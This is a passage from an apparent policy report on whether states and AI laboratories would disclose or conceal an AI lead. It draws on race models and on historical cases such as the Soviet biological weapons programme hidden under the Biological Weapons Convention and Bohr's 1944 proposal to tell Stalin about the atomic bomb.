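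The same country therefore hid its lead when its rival could respond and revealed it when its rival could not, as Green and Long's conditions predict. It is harder to establish how much the revelation achieved. Long calls it fairly effective, but he is judging his own case. Holmes (2020), in *Article Review 145*, notes that the Soviets had long preferred defence and that better missiles let them act on that preference. Some of the apparent Soviet reaction to American capabilities may have happened anyway.

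A rival can also respond by copying the capability. David Allison and Stephen Herzog discussed this risk of technological diffusion with Green and Long in their *Correspondence* (2020). Copying does a different kind of harm from a countermeasure. Silent Soviet submarines would have made the American tracking capability useless. If the Soviets had copied it instead, the Americans could still have tracked Soviet submarines but would have had to worry more about their own being tracked.

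Green and Long's framework can account for part of this objection, since a state can include copying in the responses it expects. But the objection is more serious for AI than for submarines. A navy that wants to track submarines needs ships, sensors and trained crews, whereas a laboratory that learns of a better training method may be able to use it on chips it already owns.

### Showing a lead without explaining it

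Green and Long suggest that a state can sometimes show what a capability does and hide how it works. The United States apparently did this in the 1980s with stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. A dossier from French intelligence showed what the KGB was trying to learn about Western technology. American officials allegedly used the dossier to feed the Soviets false details about stealth while letting them know that the technology was real. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence of a Soviet system that could counter stealth. This account relies partly on the claims of a man who helped design the deception, and the Soviets might have failed to counter stealth even without the deception.

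Separating the existence of a capability from its method is harder in AI, because even modest disclosures can teach a rival something:

- *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that a figure for the compute behind a model helps rivals judge how much they would have to invest to match it.
- Testers often need special techniques to draw out a model's dangerous capabilities. According to *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025), sharing these techniques could help people misuse other models.
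- Joint work on AI's threat to computer networks may require a state to describe its own networks to a rival, as *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) points out.

A demonstration could avoid most of these problems if the rival saw only the results. Suppose the rival's scientists bring 50 difficult problems that they have solved but never published. The leader's system returns the answers within an hour, without showing its reasoning, from equipment the visitors never see. The time limit makes it unlikely that a hidden team of people did the work. The rival learns that the system is very capable but learns little about how to build it.

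The rival would still learn that such a system is possible, and might spend more on building its own. The method also works better for mathematics than for cyberattacks. To prove that a model can break into a rival's military networks, the leader would have to break into one, and the rival could then fix the flaw that the model used.

Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, adds that a state should consider how quickly it can take the next step. If a stronger model is nearly ready, the state loses less by showing the current one, because its rival will be responding to a model that is about to become obsolete. Some of his other proposals would damage a transparency regime. He suggests, for instance, that the United States could hint at capabilities that do not exist, or publicise technical dead ends to make rivals waste money. A government known for such tricks would find it harder to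 convince anyone that it had a real lead. Inspections could help the leader by making its claims believable.

Governments may also stay silent out of habit. Green and Long report that very few American officials know the full range of the country's secret capabilities, and that those who do are usually too senior and busy to think much about which ones to reveal. If an AI project were under similar secrecy rules, the diplomats negotiating with a rival might not know what they could offer.

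These ideas are hard to apply to an AI breakthrough, mainly because the Americans publicised their submarine hunting only after it worked and they felt sure of keeping that ability. A government with an unfinished AI project can't yet use it to deter anyone, and its rival may still have time to catch up or attack. Green and Long's argument therefore gives states a good reason to reveal a secure lead, but much less reason to report a breakthrough they haven't yet achieved.

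### Does knowing a rival's position make a race safer?

Disclosure also affects how carefully each side develops the technology. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, model two states that compete to build something powerful and dangerous, such as advanced AI. The race works like this:

1. Each state has a capability, *x*, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
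2. Each state chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so its performance, *k*, is *x* − *s*.
3. The state with the better performance is more likely to win. State 1 wins with probability e^(*mk*₁) / (e^(*mk*₁) + e^(*mk*₂)), where *m* is the decisiveness of the race.
4. The winner uses the technology. It works with probability *s*, and otherwise a disaster harms both states equally.
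5. A state values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0 and its rival's safe victory at 1 − η, where η stands for enmity.

If *m* is 6, a state ahead by 0.1 in performance has about a 65% chance of winning. As *m* grows, even a tiny advantage becomes enough to win for certain.

In 2016, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman compared races in which states know nobody's capability, only their own, or everybody's. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) reports that they found races safest when states knew nobody's capability, and in many cases safer when states knew only their own than when they knew everybody's. Knowing everybody's capability could be safer than knowing only their own if enmity between the states was low enough.

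When the better performer always wins and both capabilities are public, the leader's safety level is its lead in capability divided by η, capped at 1. When each state knows only its own capability, the solution of Emery-Xu and colleagues reduces to *x*/(1 + η), also capped at 1. As an example, suppose μ is 2, η is 0.8 and the leader's capability is 1.6.

| Rival's capability | Risk of disaster if both capabilities are public | Risk of disaster if each state knows only its own |
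|---|---|---|
| 1.4 (close behind) | 75% | 11% |
| 0.4 (far behind) | 0% | 11% |

A leader that sees its rival close behind gives up most of its safety to stay ahead, while one that sees a wide gap can be careful. If it cannot see the rival's capability, it makes the same choice whether the gap is narrow or wide. Averaged over all possible pairs of capabilities, the risk is about 35% with public information and 27% with private. If enmity is only 0.2, public information becomes slightly safer, with a risk of 10% compared with 12%. If neither state knows even its own capability, the risk in this example is zero, because neither can tell whether cutting corners would help enough to justify the danger.

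The leader's interest follows the same pattern. With the far weaker rival, it can expect a payoff of 1 if both positions are public and 0.89 if they are private. With the close rival, it can expect only 0.25 if they are public. It would therefore want the gap to be public when it is wide and private when it is narrow. But if governments disclosed only wide leads, rivals could take silence as a sign that the race was close.

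Emery-Xu and colleagues show that public information is much less dangerous when luck matters more. Close rivals then gain less by cutting corners, and if they can see how close they are, they raise their safety quickly as *m* falls. In the case Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public information becomes the safer arrangement once *m* is below about 6.

They expect decisiveness to be high when states are confident that more effort will bring success. American physicists published openly on nuclear fission until about 1940, when they began to conceal their results because a bomb had started to look achievable. An AI breakthrough could have a similar effect. A transparency regime that had made the race safer for years, while progress was uncertain, might make it more dangerous near the end, particularly if the two sides were almost level.

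Emery-Xu and colleagues find examples of both effects of information in the Cold War. In the late 1950s the US Air Force thought that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961, when the United States learned the truth, it had 40 missiles and the Soviets had 4. Better information might have prevented the rush. By contrast, when the Soviets launched the satellite Sputnik in 1957, Washington learned that it was narrowly behind in a race it had not been treating as urgent. It sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These examples make both effects plausible but cannot show which is more common.

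The model also leaves out much of what makes governments secretive. Each state's capability is fixed, so a disclosure cannot help the rival catch up, and neither state can launch a preventive attack. In the basic version, only the winner can cause a disaster. When Emery-Xu and colleagues let the loser's carelessness cause one too, both states spend less on safety, because each bears more of the cost of its own caution than it gets of the benefit.

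### Hidden progress when both sides want to slow down

A leading state may also favour openness if it fears a disaster more than it values its lead. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would prefer a pause if every competitor paused too. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, study when such restraint could last without government intervention. They model two firms but think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

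In Fudenberg and Koh's model, AI becomes dangerous when the most capable system gets ahead of safety research, and a disaster would permanently end both firms' profits. Each firm can race, pause or keep pace with safety research. If one is caught racing, the other races too, and fear of this response can deter both from racing. Hidden progress weakens the threat, because a firm that races in secret gains a head start before its rival finds out. Fudenberg and Koh represent this delay as a fixed lag between developing a system internally and deploying it publicly.

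Suppose that a year of full-speed development raises a firm's profits by about 20% and lowers its rival's by about 10%. Both firms discount future profits at 30% a year, and safety research advances at half the top speed of AI development. These numbers are invented, but Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then give the longest lag that restraint can survive:

| Annual risk of disaster when AI is ahead of safety research | Longest lag at which restraint can last |
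|---|---|
| Below 5% | Restraint fails at any lag |
| 6% | About 10 months |
| 8% | About 3½ years |
| 10% or more | Restraint can last at any lag |

If the danger is moderate, a leader that wants both sides to slow down has to show its rival that it is not racing in secret, and it needs the same assurance in return. This supports mutual transparency more than a one-sided announcement. A leader that thinks the danger is small will prefer to race even when its rival can see everything.

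Better monitoring does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can stop development permanently but do not know whether their rival is a type that never stops. When monitoring is slow, a firm may keep racing because its rival would not notice in time if the firm stopped. Faster monitoring removes that problem but reduces what a firm loses by waiting for the other to stop first. At intermediate levels of trust, an improvement in monitoring can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, and a further improvement can restore it.

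### Is an AI lead worth hiding?

Wildeford and Delaney estimate that the United States and China are probably only months apart, so the leader may have little to hide. If so, it would lose at most those months by reporting early, and it could negotiate while it still had something to offer. But if Hendrycks and Khoja are right that automated research could greatly widen such a gap, the leader has a strong reason to stay silent.

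A lead can grow in capability without getting longer in time. Suppose the leader gets an automated research system three months before its rival, and the system doubles the speed of research. By the time the rival gets its own system, the leader has done work that would have taken six months at the old speed. The rival can now work twice as fast too, so it takes three months to reach the point where the leader is now. The lead is still three months, but the gap in capability is twice as large as it would have been at the old speed.

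Faster research alone does not make a lead permanent. A larger lead matters most if it lets the leader disarm the rival, sabotage its project or stop it from getting chips. A government that expects to do none of these things has less to gain from secrecy, even if its research is accelerating. But a rival cannot be sure of the government's intentions and may respond to the size of the lead.

Public comparisons of AI models are a poor guide to the size of the gap because they cover only released models, and Fudenberg and Koh point out that internal capabilities are often private. Two countries with similar public models could have very different ones in their laboratories, and a change at the top of the rankings may only show who released a model most recently. Either government could misjudge its lead, as the Americans misjudged Soviet missiles.

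A state may face some conditions that favour concealment and others that favour disclosure:

| Condition | Concealment is more attractive if | Disclosure is more attractive if |
|---|---|---|
| Rival's ability to respond | It can quickly copy the advance or repair the weakness | It would need years, or resources that it lacks |
| Other advantages | The state has no substitute for the capability | The state has alternatives or a stronger successor nearly ready |
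| What the rival would learn | The method, or that an uncertain approach works | Mainly the results |
| Stage of the project | It is unfinished and open to attack | It is complete and secure |
| Political use | The state wants surprise, or could win only temporary concessions | The state wants to deter, or can make its gains last |
| Distance between rivals | They are close, hostile and in a decisive race | The gap is wide, or luck matters a good deal |
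| Danger of racing | The leader thinks a disaster is unlikely | Both sides fear a disaster and can detect racing quickly |
| Value of extra time | A few months could bring a decisive capability | The rival will catch up before the lead changes much |

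## How did the Soviet Union hide a biological weapons programme under a treaty that banned it?

In April 1972 the Soviet Union signed a treaty banning biological weapons, which use bacteria, viruses or toxins from living things to harm people, animals or crops. A few months earlier, its leaders had secretly approved a huge expansion of their own programme. The programme continued under the treaty for about twenty years, and other governments had no convincing account of it until a senior scientist defected in 1989. The case is a real example of the choice that Coe and Vaynman model.

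### A treaty without inspections

President Richard Nixon announced on 25 November 1969 that the United States would end its offensive biological weapons programme. Wright, in a study of American policy, describes the decision as in some respects a compromise, in which Nixon went some way towards satisfying his critics by giving up the weapons with the least military use, but kept the option of using herbicides and tear gas in Vietnam.

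Britain, which had already abandoned its own programme, had proposed a separate treaty on biological weapons that July. Until then, negotiators had always dealt with biological and chemical weapons together. The Soviet Union opposed the idea until 1971. Leitenberg (2014) writes in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, a submission to the US Congress, that American and Soviet negotiators then settled the final text and removed the British draft's ban on research and its provision for on-site verification.

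The resulting Biological Weapons Convention bans states from developing, producing, stockpiling, acquiring, keeping or transferring biological weapons. But a laboratory could study how to make plague deadlier and call the work research, and no inspector had the right to see it. Thirty years later, governments were still arguing about whether anyone could investigate a suspected breach without the suspected state's consent (Rissanen, 2002, *Continued turbulence over BWC verification*).

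Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to expand the programme to the very end of 1971. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, gives a range of 1969 to 1971 because the official papers are still secret. By either account, Soviet leaders had already decided to break the treaty when the two superpowers signed it on 10 April 1972. It came into force in March 1975.

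### Why the leadership approved the programme

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928 and had made weapons from diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox. By the late 1960s the work had stalled. Igor Domaradskij, a scientist who later worked in the programme, claimed that military commanders had considered closing it. Zilinskas suggests that the work declined because most senior officers had come to think nuclear weapons made biological ones unnecessary, and because Soviet biology was weak. It was weak because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, whose followers kept genuine genetics out of Soviet science until 1964.

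Molecular genetics gave the programme a new purpose. Western researchers were learning to isolate genes and move them between organisms. A weapons scientist might use the same methods to make plague bacteria that resisted antibiotics, or a smallpox virus that killed more of its victims.

Yuri Ovchinnikov, a chemist who became one of the Politburo's two scientific advisers, saw that Soviet biology was falling far behind. According to a scientist who defected in 1989, Ovchinnikov sent the Communist Party's Central Committee a memorandum in 1970 or early 1971 arguing that the country needed to develop biological weapons with new techniques. He is said to have modelled it on a physicist's appeal to Stalin for a nuclear weapons programme.

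Ovchinnikov may not have cared much about weapons. Several former colleagues said he wanted political influence and money for the scientists he favoured. By one account, he said the Central Committee would not pay for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Zilinskas does not vouch for the quotation, but he reports that nearly all the weapons scientists he and Leitenberg interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win over the leadership.

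The proposal also needed support from the General Staff, to which Brezhnev left most military decisions. Its main advocate there was General Yefim Smirnov, a military doctor who had directed the programme for years. Zilinskas thinks Smirnov probably told sceptical officers that the Americans had only pretended to stop their weapons work and had moved it into companies and universities.

The General Staff had military reasons to listen. It believed the United States was ahead in strategic weapons, and it was worried about a war with China after border clashes in 1969. Zilinskas argues that biological weapons appealed to the General Staff partly because no enemy would know about them or have prepared a defence. In Green and Long's terms, such weapons were good candidates for concealment, because a rival that knew which germs to expect could start developing vaccines and treatments.

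Zilinskas points out that secrecy meant giving up deterrence. Once the Soviet Union had signed the treaty, it could not reveal the weapons without admitting a violation. But he also lists the high probability of keeping the programme secret among six reasons the Soviet Union approved it.

The American withdrawal may also have made cheating more attractive. In a 2013 lecture for CISSM, a security research centre at the University of Maryland, Leitenberg described it as an opportunity for the Soviet Union to gain an advantage nobody else would have. This fits a remark Zilinskas attributes to Brezhnev, who reportedly told the Politburo in 1971 that the Soviet Union would go along with the capitalists for a while to get their credits and technology, but would continue its military programmes.

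Brezhnev could hope to have both better relations with the West and secret weapons, because nobody could check Soviet compliance. In the invented example for Coe and Vaynman's model, a state with a 5% chance of success has a temptation to cheat of 3.1. Without any monitoring, its expected loss is only about 1, all of it from the assumption that everyone notices success. The Soviet Union could avoid even that loss, because it could make anthrax for years and leave it in storage.

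### Did American disinformation influence Moscow?

American officials had given the Soviet Union false evidence that the United States was cheating. From about 1965, the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) and the US Army tried to mislead Soviet intelligence about American chemical and biological weapons. After Nixon's announcement, they used a double agent to tell Soviet intelligence that the United States was still running a secret offensive programme. The Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Security Council did not find out about the deception until 1971. The messages had stopped by the middle of that year.

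Raymond Garthoff, a former American intelligence analyst, drew attention to the operation in his article *Polyakov's Run* (2000), where he asked whether American intelligence had been too clever. Leitenberg and Zilinskas called the operation "a horrendous mistake" in their 2012 history of the Soviet programme. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises their view that the false messages may have reinforced an existing Soviet belief that the Americans had never stopped their own programme. The timing makes this possible, since the messages arrived while Ovchinnikov and Smirnov were making their case.

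Leitenberg told Congress in 2014 that he did not think the operation had affected the Soviet decision. The Central Committee documents available to him never mentioned it, and none of the former officials and scientists he interviewed had heard of it. Soviet intelligence also never identified a site for the supposed American work.

Leitenberg's evidence is weaker than it may seem, because his documents date from 1986 to 1992 and reveal little about what persuaded the leadership in 1971. Ovchinnikov and Smirnov had both died by the end of 1989, before researchers could ask them. However, Soviet officials had reasons to be suspicious even without an American double agent. In 1967 the leadership had ordered preparations in response to the American programme, which was real at the time. When the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories in 1972, he complained that the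 visit was superficial.

Zilinskas adds that senior Soviet intelligence officers would have known that the American programme had ended, although they may not have told their subordinates. The claim that the Americans were cheating was useful to those who wanted the new programme, whether or not they believed it. The disinformation was therefore probably not a main cause of the programme, but it could have made that claim harder to dispute.

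It also undermined an unusually open act of disarmament. The United States had announced its decision publicly and let journalists watch it destroy its stocks, while another part of its government was telling Moscow that the disarmament was not sincere.

### The civilian cover

The centre of the new programme was Biopreparat, which claimed to do civilian biotechnology work but answered to a directorate of the General Staff. Chas Bartolome's *Biopreparat* (2022) dates the organisation's founding to 1971, while others date it to 1973. Both dates may be partly right, since Zilinskas reports that a top-secret edict of 1971 ordered its creation.

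The cover was believable because the Soviet Union already had a large civilian industry that grew microbes to make medicines and food supplements. Each Biopreparat institute had more than one cover story, or "legend". The open legend, told to local people and other outsiders, was that the institute did civilian research. Leitenberg estimates that about 15% of the work really was civilian. The closed legend was that the institute was developing defences against biological attack. Only people with a special clearance officially knew that the purpose was to make weapons. At Vector, the main institute for viruses, 30 of the 4,200 staff had this clearance.

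The other staff may have guessed what the work was for. Domaradskij remarked that only a very naive person would fail to understand its purpose. But staff who only suspected it had no document to show and good reason to keep quiet, particularly as the KGB, the Soviet security service, ran two departments in every institute.

Officials tried to justify the work to those who knew more. Scientists at the Defence Ministry's own institutes learned of the treaty but heard that the Americans were breaking it. Biopreparat's scientists say nobody told them about the treaty. *Pravda*, the party newspaper, reported that the treaty had come into force but did not print the clauses that contained the ban.

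The government was just as secretive towards its own members. Zilinskas writes that it classified the biological programme more highly than the nuclear one because the biological programme was about to become illegal. In the early 1990s, American researchers interviewed senior Soviet planners for a two-volume study of Soviet military strategy, but the study does not contain the words "biology" or "biological".

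The Soviet Union also hid the programme by making false declarations to other countries. When it ratified the treaty in 1975, it declared that it had no biological weapons. In the late 1980s, it reported only a defensive programme in an information exchange meant to build confidence in the treaty. Since nobody could check these reports, the exchange gave the Soviet Union an easy way to look honest.

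### How large was it?

Leitenberg told Congress that the programme had 40 to 50 research, development and production facilities and a large test site on an island in the Aral Sea. The Soviet Union held at least seven or eight of the plants in reserve for a major war. Together they could have begun making thousands of tons of biological agents within a year of being ordered to. By 1990, he said, the Soviet Union had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them.

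Other evidence supports the programme's general scale better than the exact numbers. Leitenberg's own CISSM lecture lists five main Biopreparat sites and 40 others. Adding the institutes of the Defence and Agriculture Ministries brings the total to more than 50, so the figure depends on which sites are counted. Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry, wrote in 1990 that the Defence Ministry had 12 "recipes", or weapon formulas, by 1985. Zilinskas lists 15 weaponised agents, four of which infect livestock, not people.

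Many of these figures come from the same source. Zilinskas co-wrote the 2012 history with Leitenberg, and Chas Bartolome relies on that book, so their agreement is not independent confirmation. The Zaikov letter is a better check because it comes from inside the Soviet government, although Zaikov had reasons to play the programme down. Another check came later, when British and American inspectors found large production halls, test chambers and space for weapons-filling lines at several sites, but they did not see enough of the programme to confirm the totals.

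The programme's weapons were less advanced than its research. According to Leitenberg, Soviet scientists had tested genetically modified agents and had them ready by 1990, but the stockpiles still contained only ordinary strains. The Defence Ministry had never been very enthusiastic about the new methods and kept using older ones too.

The weapons' intended targets are also unclear. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) describes a plan to spread plagues among Americans who had survived a nuclear attack. Leitenberg found no Soviet system that could deliver biological weapons to any part of the United States except Alaska, and thinks the likely targets were in Europe or China. The leadership may have approved and hidden a programme of this size without a clear idea of how it would use the weapons.

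### From Sverdlovsk to the first defector

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military production plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg. The wind carried them over part of the city and six villages beyond it. People fell ill, and Soviet officials blamed tainted meat. The military closed the plant and moved production to Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan.

The outbreak made Western governments suspicious, but proving anything from abroad was hard. American officials under Presidents Carter and Reagan protested six or seven times. The Soviet Foreign Ministry replied that the Americans were harming the treaty and destroying détente, the improved relations between the superpowers. David Kelly, a British weapons inspector, writes in *The Trilateral Agreement* (2002) that there was no concerted international response.

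Kelly thinks British and American intelligence had gathered an impressive amount of information about the programme by the mid-1980s. Leitenberg and Zilinskas, however, found the declassified reports from the 1970s meagre and often of doubtful value, and those from the 1980s only a little better. Kelly had worked for the British government and may have known of reports that they could not see. Even in his account, senior politicians did not act on the intelligence until someone from inside the programme confirmed it.

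That person was Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed Biopreparat's institute in Leningrad. He defected to Britain in 1989, in late October by most accounts, although Zilinskas says March. He told the British about the size of Biopreparat and its efforts to genetically engineer germs. By then, nearly eighteen years had passed since the decision to expand the programme, and it had been violating the treaty for more than fourteen.

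### The protest and the denials

Soviet officials knew that Pasechnik could expose them and had to decide how much to admit. Internal documents published in *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) record their debate. In December 1989, the officials decided to keep claiming that the Sverdlovsk outbreak had natural causes. The following month, the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that the outbreak was under investigation and exchanging some information with the Americans.

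Defence Minister Dmitri Yazov objected that an exchange would contradict the Soviet Union's statements that it had never had biological weapons. A day later the deputy foreign minister, Viktor Karpov, withdrew the proposal and blamed unfortunate wording. Yazov's objection helps explain why concealment is hard to end. Each denial made a later admission more embarrassing, so officials who might have preferred to tell the truth in 1990 were constrained by what others had said in 1975 and 1979.

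On 14 May 1990 the American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest in Moscow. Leitenberg places it in March, but notes by a Soviet official who received it support the May date. On 15 May Zaikov wrote to Gorbachev with a selective account of the programme. Hoffman concludes from the letter that Soviet officials were lying to the world, to each other and even to their president.

Karpov seems to have known that the Soviet denials were false. When Ken Alibek, the deputy director of Biopreparat, brought him a draft reply to the protest, Karpov told him that "none of what is written here is true". Even so, on 1 August Foreign Minister Eduard Shevardnadze told the US secretary of state, James Baker, "We have no biological weapons."

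Leitenberg counts as many as fifteen occasions between May 1990 and July 1991 when British and American leaders or diplomats pressed the Soviet government to close the programme. He is certain that Gorbachev knew about it. It is less clear why Gorbachev did not stop it, since he had accepted deep cuts in other weapons. Leitenberg's best explanation is that Gorbachev's position had become very weak. He depended on the military and the KGB, faced food shortages and demands for independence, and received false information from his generals.

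The British and American governments also had reasons not to expose the programme. They wanted Gorbachev's cooperation on Germany and on other arms agreements, and did not want to weaken him further. They told him they preferred to settle the matter quietly. The Soviet Union was caught but, unlike the cheater in Coe and Vaynman's model, lost very little of what it was getting from better relations with the West.

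The prospect of inspections did more than the protests to make the Politburo consider destroying its biological weapons stocks. It discussed doing so from November 1986, more than three years before the joint protest. Leitenberg thinks this was because negotiators were working on a chemical weapons treaty that would bring foreign inspectors to Soviet sites. The Politburo planned to destroy the stocks and the equipment for filling weapons within about eighteen months, but to keep the rest of the programme. The military and Biopreparat then got the deadline extended repeatedly. The leaders expected inspectors to have more trouble identifying the purpose of a research laboratory than finding a stockpile, so they were willing to give up the stockpile.

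### The inspections that failed

British and American inspectors first visited Biopreparat in January 1991. The parties had spent months negotiating how long each visit would last and what the inspectors could see, which gave the institutes time to clean up and prepare their stories.

According to Kelly, who took part in all the visits, officials at Obolensk kept the inspectors out of the plague laboratories and some test chambers, supposedly because of quarantine rules. He also reports that technical staff at Vector admitted working on smallpox before senior officials contradicted them, and that officials at Pasechnik's old institute said machines for milling material into fine particles were for grinding salt. Such explanations were hard to disprove on the spot because biological equipment, unlike a missile, usually also has a peaceful use.

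The Soviet Union also demanded visits to the United States. In December 1991 its inspectors saw old storage bunkers and disused production equipment from before 1969, and claimed that the Americans were keeping their programme in reserve.

After the Soviet Union collapsed, President Boris Yeltsin of Russia admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed and had continued until March of that year. Leitenberg says the Americans forced the admission. Yeltsin ordered the programme to end but left the officials who had run it in their posts. In September, Russia, the United States and Britain issued a joint statement in which Russia promised to allow visits to any non-military biological site. This began the trilateral process. Leitenberg says Russia also promised access to the Defence Ministry's laboratories, on terms still to be negotiated.

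In 1993 and 1994 the British and Americans could choose only four Russian sites to visit, two of which had other suspicious facilities next to them. The Russians offered to let the inspectors into neighbouring facilities only if they gave up a visit elsewhere. The inspectors still found production equipment in hardened buildings and other evidence of weapons work after 1975. The visits supported Pasechnik's account, but Kelly judged that they did not produce a "smoking gun".

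Alibek, who defected in 1992, had been on the Soviet side during the earlier visits and could confirm that his colleagues had deceived the inspectors. Kelly considers information from defectors crucial, because without it the inspectors would have had little to check the Soviet explanations against. An agreement that depends on such people would have to protect them.

Russian inspectors visited two American sites owned by the drug company Pfizer. Pfizer was worried about its commercial secrets and let them in only after Vice-President Al Gore personally intervened. Kelly thinks the visits were unlikely to have harmed the company, but they alarmed the American drug industry.

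In negotiations on the military sites, Russia insisted on agreeing detailed rules and definitions first, and asked for access to American military laboratories overseas. The process ended in 1996, when the American secretary of state did not answer a letter from the Russian foreign minister. Russia had still not let inspectors into the Defence Ministry's three main laboratories when Leitenberg testified in 2014. Under Vladimir Putin, Russia has returned to claiming that the Soviet programme was purely defensive.

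Treaty members also tried to add the verification that negotiators had removed two decades earlier. A group of experts began studying possible measures in Geneva in March 1992, and negotiations on a verification protocol began in 1995. The United States rejected the draft in 2001. Zanders, Hart and Kuhlau (2002), in *Chemical and biological weapon developments and arms control*, write that few states had expected the United States to reject the negotiations themselves as well as the text. Kelly believes the drug industry's reaction to the Pfizer visits contributed to the decision.

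### How far the case applies to AI

The Soviet case is strong evidence that a government may sign a ban it has already decided to break if nobody can check. It is much weaker evidence on this report's main question, whether a working transparency regime would collapse when one party nears a breakthrough. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspections for the Soviet Union to evade or block, and Soviet leaders never had to decide whether to stop reporting honestly because they had never started.

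Genetic engineering played a role somewhat like that of a breakthrough. It revived a declining programme and gave the leadership a reason to expect far better weapons. But those expectations rested on a young science, which after nearly twenty years had not changed what was in the stockpiles. A government whose laboratory is a few months from a decisive AI system would expect a more definite gain and have much less time to think about it.

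The difference in timing also makes the eventual discovery of the Soviet programme less reassuring. The programme lasted for decades, so Pasechnik exposed it while it still mattered. If a secret AI project needed only a year, an informant who came forward proportionally as late would give rivals almost no warning. Most of the staff might also have little to reveal, because a laboratory could keep its engineers working on what looked like an ordinary commercial model and tell only a few people how the government intended to use it.

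The convention also banned the whole activity, so the Soviet Union could not admit to any part of its programme without confessing to a crime. Fear of confessing kept Soviet officials repeating their story in 1990. A duty to warn, such as the one Daley proposes, would remove that fear but not the wish to surprise a rival, which was one of the programme's original attractions.

Private companies would probably cause more trouble in AI than they did in the trilateral process. Biopreparat belonged to the Soviet state, and Pfizer's plants were a minor part of the exchange. In the United States, the most important AI laboratories are private companies, and their methods are worth a great deal to competitors. A visit to a drug company needed the vice-president's help and still contributed to the loss of a treaty protocol, so Chinese inspectors at a leading AI laboratory would meet at least as much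 resistance, even if the laboratory had nothing illegal to hide.

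## What do other cases of concealment and suspicion show?

The Soviet biological weapons programme ran under a treaty without inspections, so it reveals little about how states behave when somebody is checking. Four other cases provide some of the missing evidence. The United States and Britain built the atomic bomb before any agreement on such weapons existed. Iraq was subject to some of the most intrusive inspections ever attempted. The Soviet Union built a radar that violated a treaty and was visible to American satellites. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that international inspectors had visited for years.

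### The atomic bomb and Bohr's proposal

In 1943 the United States and Britain were working on the atomic bomb without telling the Soviet Union, their ally against Germany. They had made no promise to Moscow about such weapons, so they were not cheating. They had to decide whether to offer an agreement before the bomb existed.

Niels Bohr, a Danish physicist who had helped explain nuclear fission, escaped from occupied Denmark that autumn and became an adviser to the project. He expected the Soviet Union to build its own bomb eventually, whatever the West did. He therefore wanted Roosevelt and Churchill to tell Stalin that the project existed, while keeping the design secret, and to use the news to open talks on joint control. Bohr thought they had to do this before the bomb was ready, because an early message might look like an offer but would look like a threat if it came after the bomb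 had destroyed a city.

Bohr met Churchill in May 1944, and the meeting went badly. Churchill reportedly said that the new bomb would simply be bigger than existing ones, and that he and Roosevelt could settle any postwar problems between themselves. Roosevelt seemed much more sympathetic when he saw Bohr in August. But in September the two leaders rejected the idea in a short memorandum and ordered enquiries to make sure that Bohr leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians". Churchill also suggested locking Bohr up.

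Soviet spies in London had already uncovered the secret, reporting on the British bomb project in the autumn of 1941, nearly four years before the first test. Georgy Flyorov, a young Soviet physicist, inferred much the same thing from journals in a library. In 1940 he had helped to discover that uranium sometimes splits without any outside trigger, and early in 1942, while serving in the air force, he searched foreign journals for responses to the discovery. He found none, and then noticed that American and British physicists, including the best known in the field, had stopped publishing on fission altogether. Flyorov concluded that the work had become a military secret, and in April he wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project.

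His letter was probably not decisive, since Stalin's government also had the spies' reports when it restarted uranium research that September. But Flyorov's reasoning shows how secrecy can itself be evidence of a secret project. An AI laboratory that suddenly stopped publishing would give rivals a similar hint, although companies already withhold so much that the change might be hard to notice.

President Truman finally mentioned the bomb to Stalin on 24 July 1945, eight days after the first test. He said only that the United States had a new weapon of unusual destructive force. Stalin showed little interest, but two weeks after Hiroshima he put his security chief, Lavrenty Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a Soviet bomb.

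The Soviet Union's first bomb, tested in August 1949, was a copy of an American plutonium design. Two spies, Klaus Fuchs and Theodore Hall, had supplied the design separately, which reassured the Soviets that it was not a trick. The Soviets also learned from an official account of the project that the US government released days after Hiroshima. It left out many of the methods, but Soviet engineers used it as a checklist of problems to solve. Bohr's distinction between revealing a project and revealing its methods was sound in principle, but even a carefully edited account helped a rival.

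It is hard to say whether Bohr's proposal would have worked. Stalin already knew about the project, so telling him would have given away very little, but Roosevelt and Churchill did not know how thoroughly his spies had penetrated it. Stalin would probably have wanted his own bomb anyway. In 1946 the United States proposed international control, but the Soviet Union rejected the plan, which would have brought in inspectors while the Americans still had their bombs. Bohr's supporters can reply that the offer came too late, as he had warned.

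The case does support the claims that a state close to a decisive capability will resist transparency and that the expected length of its lead affects the decision. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who oversaw American wartime science, thought in September 1944 that a rival could catch up in three or four years, and they argued for openness. General Leslie Groves, who ran the bomb project, favoured secrecy. He guessed that the Soviets might need twenty years, but they took four.

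Early detection gave the Soviet Union nearly four years of warning, but that was not enough time to respond. It was fighting for survival against Germany and lacked uranium, so it could not start a full-scale project until the war ended.

### Iraq

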